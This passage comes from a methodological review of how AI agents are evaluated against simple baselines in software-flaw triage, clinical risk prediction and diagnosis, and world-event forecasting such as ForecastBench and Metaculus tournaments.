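DeepSeek's agent is exactly as accurate as the constant answer, "false alarm", but a security team could use it because it cleared more than a third of the false alarms without dismissing a real flaw. The paper's abstract highlights that GPT-5's agent identified 93.3% of false alarms. The constant answer would have identified all of them, and GPT-5's agent also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws.

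A second test is much more favourable to agents. Xiong and Zhang took 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, choosing flaws whose fixes came at least ten months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes. Of these alerts, 28 were real, so always answering "real" would be right 56% of the time. Claude, running in the SWE-agent program, was right on 48 of the 50. It correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real flaws. Asked directly, without the agent program, the same model recognised only 8 of the false alarms. The sample is too small to estimate precisely how often the agent would dismiss a real flaw, since one miss in 28 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 18%.

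## Clinical prediction and diagnosis

Medical claims about language models concern two tasks, risk prediction and diagnosis. Risk prediction means estimating whether a patient will die, return to hospital or need intensive care. Most of the inputs are measurements that staff take for nearly every patient, and hospitals know what happened to thousands of earlier patients, so regressions, boosted trees and published risk scores are established baselines. In diagnosis, the input is the patient's account or a doctor's write-up, and there are thousands of possible answers. Diagnosis has no standard statistical baseline, and researchers mostly compare agents with doctors or other language models.

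### Scores and regressions that hospitals already have

The simplest baselines are early-warning scores, which nurses can add up at the bedside. NEWS2, the 2017 version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, gives up to three points for each abnormal vital sign. For example, a patient might breathe 22 times a minute (2 points) and have a pulse of 112 (2), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1). No single reading is alarming, but the total of 7 is high enough to require an emergency response.

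*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) points out that such scores leave out laboratory results and can't detect trends, so a heart rate that has risen from 70 to 100 in four hours counts the same as one that has been at 100 all day. A regression can include both, and *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (2025) calls logistic regression a strong baseline for predicting deterioration. Boosted trees are often somewhat better. In the clinical studies that *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reviews, logistic regression typically scored 0.78 to 0.80 and boosted trees 0.83 to 0.87, although the diseases and metrics varied between studies.

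### Models from 2024 and 2025

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared three multi-agent systems, in which several language models take on roles and discuss each patient, with single language models and conventional methods. Two of the tasks used records from a Boston hospital, and the third used records of COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

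| Method | Death in hospital, Boston | Readmission in 30 days, Boston | Death from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.981 |
| AdaCare, a neural network | 0.943 | 0.823 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.769 | 0.627 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.627 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.840 | 0.739 | 0.856 |
| ColaCare, multi-agent | 0.829 | 0.689 | 0.893 |
| ReConcile, multi-agent | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.936 |

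The paper's conclusion that conventional methods are clearly superior holds for AdaCare, but AdaCare is hardly a simple baseline, since it is a specialised network that reads the whole sequence of a patient's measurements. The boosted trees did worse than every multi-agent system on both Boston tasks. They were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave them data from only each patient's latest visit, while AdaCare received data from every visit. The researchers could easily have added columns for earlier values.

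The test was also small. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that some of the same researchers published a year later, includes several scores identical to these. It reports that only 17 of the 200 Boston test patients died. With so few deaths, the gap in ROC area between AdaCare and GPT-4o could be partly luck, though the gap in average precision (0.82 against 0.42) is much harder to explain that way. *ClinicRealm* also describes the mortality task as retrospective, since the methods use data from the entire stay. A network given a dying patient's last measurements may score better than it would with only the data available on the day of admission.

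Wang, You and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem in *REACT-LLM* by using only what staff recorded by the end of the first 24 hours in intensive care. They tested 15 language models on seven outcomes. They also trained six conventional methods on 6,600 patients and tested every method on 600 others. The table gives the ROC areas for five of the outcomes on the older of the study's two datasets.

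| Outcome | Logistic regression | Best conventional method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.523 |
| Sepsis | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of arrival | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.646 |

Logistic regression beat the best of the 15 language models on all five, even though Wang and colleagues left the conventional methods at their default settings. Boosted trees had an area under the ROC curve of 0.909 for predicting death in hospital, which suggests that the 0.646 in MedAgentBoard was due more to the inputs than to the method.

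A language model beat the best conventional method in only one of 210 comparisons (15 models, seven outcomes and two measures). In predicting early intensive care, a Gemini Flash model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.8540, against 0.8473 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Nearly 70% of the patients had this outcome, so ranking them at random would score about 0.70. With 600 patients, the lead of 0.0067 could easily be due to chance. The same model's area under the ROC curve was 0.09 lower than that of the best conventional method.

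The language models did worst at predicting readmission, with 13 of the 15 models ranking patients slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that they gave the highest risks to the sickest patients. About 27% of the patients died in hospital and so couldn't be readmitted. If those patients stayed in the readmission test, a model that ranked all of them first and everyone else at random would have an ROC area of only 0.34. A regression learns from past outcomes that the sickest patients often aren't readmitted, whereas a model working from general medical knowledge has to infer this.

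Multi-agent systems have had trouble predicting readmission too. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), the final predicted probability of death tended to rise with the evidence that two "analyst" agents had found about each patient (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.56 on two datasets). For readmission, the correlations were only −0.02 and 0.07. Both analysts had defaulted to the same base rate, which an evaluator could have supplied without using agents.

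### A study in which logistic regression came last

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025) seem to offer a counterexample. They predicted from doctors' notes whether a patient's shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) would become abnormal the next day. Language models turned the notes into numbers, which five standard classifiers used to make the predictions. Logistic regression had the lowest accuracy, at 46% with numbers from GatorTron, a model trained on clinical text. A random forest using the same numbers produced the study's headline result, a weighted recall of 80.5%.

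Weighted recall equals accuracy, and 355 of the 442 patients stayed normal, so always answering "normal" is right 80.3% of the time. The headline result is barely better than that. Logistic regression did badly because of where its cut-off fell, but it ranked patients best in the main comparison, with an ROC area of 0.75, using word vectors from an older and much simpler method. The best ROC area with GatorTron was 0.68.

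The obvious baseline is today's shock index, since a patient at 0.68 seems more likely to cross the threshold of 0.7 tomorrow than a patient at 0.50. Malhotra and colleagues had the heart rates and blood pressures, because they used them to define the outcome, but they gave the classifiers only the notes, with all digits removed.

Some comparisons with older models are close. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) compares a regression with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. If a support service contacted the 1% of veterans each model ranked at highest risk, the regression's list would include 12.7% of those who become homeless over three months and Llama's list 13.9%, with widely overlapping intervals. Both lists are far better than choosing veterans at random, which would reach 1% of those who become homeless, but a service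 would need another reason to pay for the language model.

### Models from 2026

Newer models do better. *TIR-EC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent comparison, covers three outcomes in an emergency department: whether the hospital admits the patient, whether the patient's vital signs become dangerous within two hours, and whether a discharged patient returns within two weeks. The reported F1 is the average over the three tasks.

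| Method | Admission, ROC area | Dangerous vital signs, ROC area | Return visit, ROC area | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.652 | 0.609 | 48.5% |
| MC-BEC, an earlier emergency-care model | 0.830 | 0.640 | 0.593 | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.892 | 0.692 | 0.625 | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.862 | 0.712 | 0.676 | 47.6% |

Both language models ranked patients better than the conventional methods on all three tasks without any training on this hospital's patients, much as 2026 models beat boosted trees on Fezzi's cancer trials. XGBoost had a higher F1 score than both, but that is weak evidence against the language models. GPT-5.6 Sol identified only 2% of the return visits because it almost never gave one a probability above 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster would rarely do so either when roughly one patient in five returns.

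The size of the lead is uncertain. The frontier models' recall figures fit counts out of 36 patients with dangerous vital signs and 49 return visits, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 2% is one patient. XGBoost's recall for return visits, 60.6%, doesn't match any whole number out of 49. Its score may come from a different sample or an average of several runs, and either would make the comparison less direct. The admission result is firmer because it rests on about 240 admitted patients and the gap is larger. Some of the lead may also come from the radiology reports in the records, which a language model can read but boosted trees can't. The comparison leaves out NEWS2, although two of the three tasks are close to what nurses use it for.

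The paper is mainly about a small agent that chooses which parts of a patient's record to look up. Before training it, Hu and colleagues investigated why language models perform worse than trees. Trees and logistic regression improved steadily as they received more groups of measurements, while the language models improved less and erratically. A language model did better when it received only the groups that were most useful to the trees, but the trees were still well ahead. Among 100 patients whom the trees got right and a small model got wrong, most of the model's errors came from misjudging evidence it had already looked up. In one case, it did not count borderline vital signs as a warning, while the trees correctly did. This fits Dawes's view that experts are better at finding evidence than at weighing it.

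The researchers addressed this by using boosted trees to guide the agent's training. The trained agent had the highest F1 of any method and an ROC area second only to Claude Opus 5's. When the researchers stopped rewarding it for looking up information that was important to the trees' predictions, its average ROC area fell to 0.677, slightly below XGBoost's 0.688. A hospital that wants this agent therefore still needs the labelled data and the trees.

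Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on survival times in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, giving the language model and the statistical baseline the same variables. They wrote each cancer patient's data as a short text, asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long the patient would live, and compared its answers with those of random survival forests, a version of random forests for survival times. The test covered five cancers in each of two groups of patients.

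The errors in years were often similar. For lung cancer in one group, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 2.35 years on average and the forest by 2.16. For prostate cancer, GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate (5.52 years against 6.58). But the forest was better in all ten comparisons at predicting which of two patients would live longer. For the same prostate cancer patients, it ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

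The missing baseline is one that predicts the same typical survival time for every patient with a given cancer. For prostate patients, it could have a reasonably small error in years, but it would do no better than chance at predicting which of two patients would live longer. Without that baseline's error, it is hard to say how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy reflects the individual patient and how much reflects knowing roughly how long people live with each cancer. That general knowledge may still be useful to a patient who asks "how long do I have?", but it won't help a clinic decide whom to see first.

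### Calibration

Neither MedAgentBoard nor REACT-LLM measured calibration, and language models have usually done poorly when researchers have measured it. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues report conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol. They write in their results section that it failed the calibration test for every cancer in both groups, but in their discussion that it passed for two cancers in one group. Either way, it failed at least eight of the ten tests. The forests passed for all five cancers in one group and mostly failed in the other.

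Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, took the probability that a model assigned to its own one-word answer, such as "dies". Nearly all these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. Recalibration brought the scores level with those of the best conventional methods, which the researchers had not recalibrated. The choice of recalibration method mattered because they had as few as ten patients to fit it on. Platt scaling pushed all the probabilities into a narrow band, which made the net benefit worse than without recalibration on two of the three datasets.

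Training can also build in miscalibration. Hu and colleagues reward their agent with $1-(p-t)^2$, where $p$ is its probability and $t$ is a target. This looks like a Brier score, but the target isn't the outcome. For a patient who has the outcome, $t$ is the trees' probability or 0.5, whichever is higher, and for anyone else it is whichever is lower. Take a group of patients with a true risk of 10%, which the trees estimate correctly. One in ten has a target of 0.5 and the rest have a target of 0.1, so the agent earns most by forecasting

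$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

At a true risk of 25%, the best forecast is 31%. These distortions are modest, and a hospital could correct them if it knew about them, but the paper reports only rankings and F1 scores.

A prompted model's probabilities can also depend on how the request is worded. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compares a conventional model with language models at predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, using the same inputs. The language models ranked patients moderately well, but which patients they classified as likely to die changed substantially with the prompt. An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the best one is tuning the language model, and should tune the baseline too.

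### Diagnosis and treatment

Language models most clearly outperform older methods on written medical questions. In *MedAgentBoard*, DeepSeek-V3 answered 89.9% of a sample of US licensing-exam questions correctly when it reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over several attempts. The best multi-agent system got 85.3%, and two older language models that the researchers had trained for the task got 32% and 37%. On questions about pathology images, a specialised image model did better than the best multi-agent system, scoring 91.4% to its 75.9%.

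Real patients don't come with a short list of possible answers, as exam questions do, so one fair baseline is a list of the most common diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, age and sex. If the three most common causes account for 70% of the chest pain that a clinic sees, an agent that includes the right diagnosis in its top three 75% of the time adds little. The same list would do badly on the cases that journals publish, because editors choose them for being unusual. A high score on those cases shows that an agent can recognize rare diseases, but not how often it would suggest one to a patient with a common problem such as a pulled muscle.

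A few diagnoses have established scores, such as the Alvarado score for appendicitis, which adds up points for symptoms, examination findings and white-cell counts. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes direct uses of language models for appendicitis in children as still exploratory. It also cites a systematic review of language models in paediatric and surgical care, which found that tests at outside hospitals and in real clinical work were largely absent.

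*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a patient's way of speaking does not change the diagnosis, based on 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the strongest available. This is reassuring about fairness, but a program that gave every patient the same diagnosis would pass the test perfectly, so accuracy has to be tested as well.

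Researchers do compare models with doctors on treatment advice, which is closer to diagnosis than to risk prediction. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called HCC-STAR to read liver-cancer records, rank treatments and estimate survival. On 60 cases, its first choice agreed with a panel of senior specialists 79.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for four mid-level doctors and 63.3% for three junior ones. When the doctors saw the model's advice, agreement rose to 73.0% for the junior group and fell to 63.2% for the mid-level group, so both groups would have agreed with the panel more often if they had always followed the model's first choice.

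The paper estimates a median survival of 51 months if patients had followed HCC-STAR's recommendations, against 29 and 32 months under two treatment guidelines. When a patient had not received the recommended treatment, the researchers used the survival time of another patient who had. Surgeons operate on people who are fit enough for surgery, and those people live longer. A rule that recommended surgery to everyone would therefore also get a long median survival by this method, perhaps longer than the model's. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the confounding and call the estimates illustrative, but testing that rule would have shown how large the problem is.

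| Study | Task | Compared with | Simple baseline to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAgentBoard* | Exam questions | Single models, older language models | A text search that picks the option closest to a textbook passage |
| *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* | Same cases, different wording | Other language models | The commonest diagnosis for each complaint |
| Cui and colleagues | Liver-cancer treatment | Doctors, guidelines, other language models | The commonest treatment at each stage of disease |
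| Hu and colleagues | Emergency outcomes | Trees, neural networks, other language models | NEWS2, or the patient's current vital signs |

### "Conventional models need labelled local data"

A serious argument for leaving out conventional baselines is that a regression needs data from hundreds of past patients with known outcomes, recorded in the same fields and format for every patient. A language model can read whatever notes a hospital has and give answers from the first day of use.

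Cui and colleagues compared HCC-STAR, a language model, with boosted trees and other conventional methods on data from a US cancer registry, and HCC-STAR predicted survival better. At 12 Chinese hospitals, they dropped those baselines because the formats and available variables differed from the registry's, and wrote that the methods "cannot generalize" there. They compared HCC-STAR there only with cancer staging systems and other language models. HCC-STAR correctly predicted which patient would survive longer in 73.7% of pairs, against 66% to 68% for the staging systems and 70% to 73% for general models such as GPT-5.

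The registry data included age, sex, tumour size, a blood marker called AFP, and the standard tumour stage, and the hospitals recorded all of these for at least some patients. The researchers excluded anyone without a complete stage from the survival test, so a regression on age, sex and stage, fitted to the US data, could have been applied to essentially all 4,190 remaining patients. It might still have performed worse than the AI, but it would have been a stronger baseline than stage alone, which puts patients into a few large groups and can't rank patients within a group.

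The hospitals also had labelled data. Scoring an agent's forecasts requires known outcomes, and an evaluator can use those same outcomes to fit a baseline. Here, the evaluator could fit a regression on 11 hospitals, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test. Lack of labels is therefore rarely a good reason to leave a baseline out of a large evaluation, though it can be a good reason for a new hospital to start with a language model.

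Bigan and Dufour, who work for a company called TinyPred, trained five conventional methods on 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients and put the same patients' data in the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The three datasets covered deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and types of leukaemia, and were published after the models' training cutoffs. With ten patients, both language models clearly beat every conventional method on all three datasets, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.78 and 0.94. The conventional methods needed about 50 patients to do as well.

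The language models' advantage came from medical knowledge. When the researchers replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and rescaled the numbers, they did no better than the conventional methods. Ten patients are too few for a conventional method to learn that kidney failure is dangerous in sepsis, but this fact appears many times in the text language models are trained on.

A published clinical score also contains medical knowledge, and it needs no local patients. The sepsis data included oxygen levels, platelets, bilirubin, blood pressure, a coma score and creatinine, which are the main components of SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. Bigan and Dufour didn't include SOFA as a baseline. A language model that beats a regression trained on ten patients is therefore beating a method that no hospital would use for sepsis, since doctors would use SOFA first.

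*ClinicRealm* has a similar gap. In predicting the Boston deaths, GPT-4o had an ROC area of 0.860, while the best of 11 conventional methods trained on ten patients reached 0.800. The 11 included seven neural networks but no logistic regression or clinical score. On the COVID-19 patients, boosted trees trained on only ten patients reached 0.994, so the number of labels needed depends heavily on the task.

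Any advantage a language model has on very small datasets can disappear with somewhat more data. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* compared a language-model classifier with TabPFN, a neural network that learned general patterns from artificial tables and isn't a language model. TabPFN's area under the ROC curve was 0.095 higher with 50 labelled patients, supplemented by synthetic ones, and 0.044 higher with 350.

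The other half of the reply, about notes, is stronger because notes can contain information that isn't in any of the record's structured fields. *ClinicRealm* predicted deaths from what staff wrote in the first 24 hours. Without any training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for a version of GatorTron trained for it. The paper calls the newer models' advantage on notes decisive, but only 20 of the 200 patients in this test died, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. In another test, scores for predicting death reached 0.979, but those predictions used discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know whether the patient survived.

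The comparisons on clinical notes used only language models as baselines. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) likewise reports gains over an untrained version of the same model and, by a small margin, over GPT-5. A regression on word counts can also make use of notes, though crudely. On software flaws, one such regression came within three percentage points of a trained language model, and running one on a hospital's notes would take minutes.

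Giving a language model more input doesn't always improve its predictions. In *ClinicRealm*, GPT-5's area under the ROC curve for predicting death was 0.976 with discharge summaries alone and 0.920 when it also had the structured records.

*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) makes a weaker version of the reply, based on privacy. A random forest gave the best result among the conventional methods, but the paper still favors language models in practice, on the grounds that they can work from a description without exact laboratory values. However, a description can identify a patient as easily as a table can, and a random forest runs on the hospital's own computer, so no data has to leave the hospital.

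The reply is strongest for predictions that depend on something only the notes contain, and for new or rare diseases, where few outcomes have been recorded and nobody has published a score. For common conditions, someone has usually published a formula, and the difficulty may be choosing one. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (2026) warns of "tool fatigue" as such formulas multiply, and suggests that a language model could pick the one that suits the patient. It describes an agent, AgentMD, that already selects and applies risk calculators in this way. The published formula still makes the prediction, so the formula alone is the natural baseline for the agent.

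An evaluator can test the reply by adding two comparisons. The first is a transported baseline, which is a published risk score or a regression fitted elsewhere, run on whatever fields the new hospital has, with typical values in place of missing ones. If its probabilities are too high or too low overall, a few dozen local outcomes are often enough to correct the average. The second is a learning curve, which compares the agent's performance with that of a regression fitted to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 local patients. If the regression matches the agent at some point on the curve, a hospital that treats 200 such patients a year could estimate how many months or years the agent's advantage would last.

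## Forecasting world events

Many political and economic events have no long record of similar cases, so the strongest baseline for an agent is often a market price. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasts, which collects forecasts from many systems and scores them as events unfold. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. That comparison doesn't show whether agents also beat a baseline that uses no language model.

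### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Each round has 500 questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people trade on events or forecast them. One example is "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" A program generates the dataset questions from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages. They typically ask whether a number will have risen by a later date, and forecasters answer each question for up to eight dates.

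*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the organisers supply a market price with each market question. The price is from the day they built the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

The leaderboard reports the Brier Index:

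$$BI = 100 \times \left(1-\sqrt{BS}\right)$$

where $BS$ is the average Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The square root gives more credit for an improvement when the errors are already small. Lowering the Brier score from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the index by 2.4 points, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.19 raises it by only 1.1.

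Forecasters answer different questions, some much harder than others, so the organisers adjust for difficulty before they take the square root. They subtract each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error and add back the average difficulty of all questions. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose that price is 70%, an agent says 60%, and the event doesn't happen. The market's squared error is 0.49 and the agent's is 0.36, so the agent beats the market by 0.13, although both put the event above 50%. For a dataset question, the organisers estimate the difficulty from how well the forecasters did on it. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score.

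### Agents and human experts

In July 2026, a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI led the AI entries. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a test with too few questions would also give high p-values. By August, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 entries did so on dataset questions in a preliminary table.

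The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison with AI relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, which the institute considers better evidence that AI matches superforecasters than that it surpasses them.

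Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects mainly to the human sample in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, largely alone and with few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also argues that a sports database or climate records could settle many of the "market" questions, including the one about Messi.

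For market questions, the age of the human forecasts matters less than it seems, because the adjusted score measures everyone against the market price of the time. The comparison is fair if prices in 2026 are about as accurate, on similar questions, as prices were in 2024. If prices have improved since then, a lead over them is harder to achieve now, and the comparison favours the superforecasters. The objection about working alone is stronger. The benchmark uses the median of several superforecasters, which captures some of the advantage of a group but none of the benefit of discussion. (A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that setting a single model against a crowd's median is unfair to the model. That hardly applies to Cassi's system, which combines several models.)

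The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. More recent human forecasts come from Metaculus tournaments, where AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also picks the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so the selection doesn't depend on luck on the shared ones. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

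| Tournament | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 49% when the professionals gave it 60%. At −1.3, the bots would have given it just over 59%. The spring result rests on 99 questions, and its interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could be ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference was not close to significant either (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's older tournaments as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, but the 2026 results don't show such a lead. Four of the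 ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

These tournaments compare the bots with excellent human forecasters but not with a simple statistical baseline. One spring question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. An obvious baseline would be the previous year's figure, adjusted for the recent trend. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of either team's accuracy required judgement.

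### A baseline made of prices and base rates

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) compares its agent with a baseline that uses no language model. For a market question, the baseline's forecast is the market price. For a dataset question, it is the base rate for that source and type of question.

Murphy compared four agents on 200 market and 200 dataset questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025. Three were near the top of the leaderboard in April 2026, and the fourth was Murphy's own Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). BLF takes up to ten steps, such as web searches, and keeps a running summary of the evidence and a probability. It works through each question several times and combines the answers. All four agents used the market price. The table gives the baseline's Brier Index, without the difficulty adjustment, and each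 agent's lead over it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead.

| Forecaster | Market | Dataset | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and base rates | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| BLF | +2.3 | +4.5* | +3.4* |
| Cassi | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (October only) | −1.9 | +4.7* | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B (November only) | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Only BLF clearly beat the baseline overall. Grok and Cassi had small leads that could be due to chance, and Foresight was slightly behind the baseline, which costs almost nothing to run.

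About two-thirds of BLF's overall lead comes from dataset questions. The rest comes from the November market questions, since BLF was 0.1 points behind the market price in October. BLF lowered the Brier score from about 0.174 to 0.139 on dataset questions and from about 0.034 to 0.026 on market questions. Both reductions are between a fifth and a quarter of the baseline's score. The market gain would therefore be valuable if it were real, but 200 market questions are too few to tell.

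The dataset gain has stronger statistical support, but its baseline is weak. Suppose a question asks in late October whether a French town will be warmer in 90 days than it is today. The base rate for temperature questions asked throughout the year might be close to 50%, but a table of monthly averages would show that the answer is almost certainly no. An agent that looks up the climate would easily beat the base rate, and so would the table. A standard time-series formula could do the same for unemployment or share prices. Beating 58.3 is therefore much weaker evidence of an agent's skill than beating 81.5 would be.

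Cassi, Grok and Foresight submitted their forecasts before the events, while Murphy ran BLF afterwards. A check flagged later information in only 1.5% of the search results that BLF read, but even a little leakage would favour BLF. Murphy also calls the comparisons with the other agents exploratory and didn't correct their significance tests for multiple testing.

An agent that sees the market price can still do worse than the price alone. Murphy ran a version of the agent that saw the price and could search but didn't keep the running summary. On the market questions it scored between 78.9 and 80.4, depending on the language model, compared with 81.5 for the price alone.

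### The copier line

The same seems to be true across most of the leaderboard. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, published the code and the method for recomputing every figure. By 11 August 2026, 527 entries had forecasts on at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its squared errors and the market's, and computed a bootstrap interval. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

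The correction is necessary because 527 tests will produce some lucky winners. If an entry is exactly as accurate as the market, a 95% interval will still put it wholly ahead 2.5% of the time. The uncorrected test put 437 entries clearly behind, which leaves 90 that might be level. If all 90 were level, about two would look like winners by luck, and exactly two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. For a lone winner among 527 entries, it requires a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. (When most entries fail, the procedure can use a looser threshold, which is probably why the corrected count of losers is 442 rather than 437.)

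Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it had come top on market questions. The August test reuses many of the same results, so any luck that put the system on top in July would also improve its August result.

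Dominus describes the 442 entries in the headline count as worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Compared with the older price, all the entries would look roughly 0.008 better. Fewer than 442 would then be clearly behind, and one or two might be ahead even after correction. Agents with search tools may have found newer prices themselves, so it isn't obvious which price is the right baseline for them.

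Dominus does make the comparison with the older price on the leaderboard's own scale, though without a significance test. A forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would get a market score of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. The calculation takes the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, adds 0.0076 because the price is ten days old, and converts the sum to the Brier Index:

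$$100 \times \left(1-\sqrt{0.0769+0.0076}\right) = 70.93$$

| Forecaster | Market score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a baseline that copies the market price. ForecastBench's own models gained over 16 points when they were shown the price, but they would have gained almost 3 more by repeating it. A score of 68.1 is well above the 50 from constant guessing, so a reader who saw only that score could easily mistake it for evidence of forecasting skill.

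This analysis and the claim of parity can both be true because the first compares Cassi with the market and the second compares it with superforecasters. Cassi's average squared error was 0.022 below the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 below the market's on their own questions. The difference of 0.005 is too small to detect with so few human forecasts, which is why the institute found parity. The leads over the market are larger but also uncertain. Their intervals are 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi and 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters, and neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. For the best system, "as good as superforecasters" therefore means roughly "probably somewhat better than the market price", and most of the other entries are worse than the price.

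The copier's baseline score also changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts. Newly resolved questions had raised the average difficulty, which the organisers add back to everyone's score. For the same reason, the copier's 70.9 is not comparable with the 81.5 that the price scored in Murphy's test, which used other questions and no adjustment.

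### What an agent adds to the price

When every forecaster on a leaderboard can see the market price, the leaderboard can't separate an agent's skill from the market's. A cleaner test runs the agent with and without the price and also scores the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 76 ForecastBench market questions, using an agent built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

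| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price, without search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Agent with search, without the price | 0.085 |
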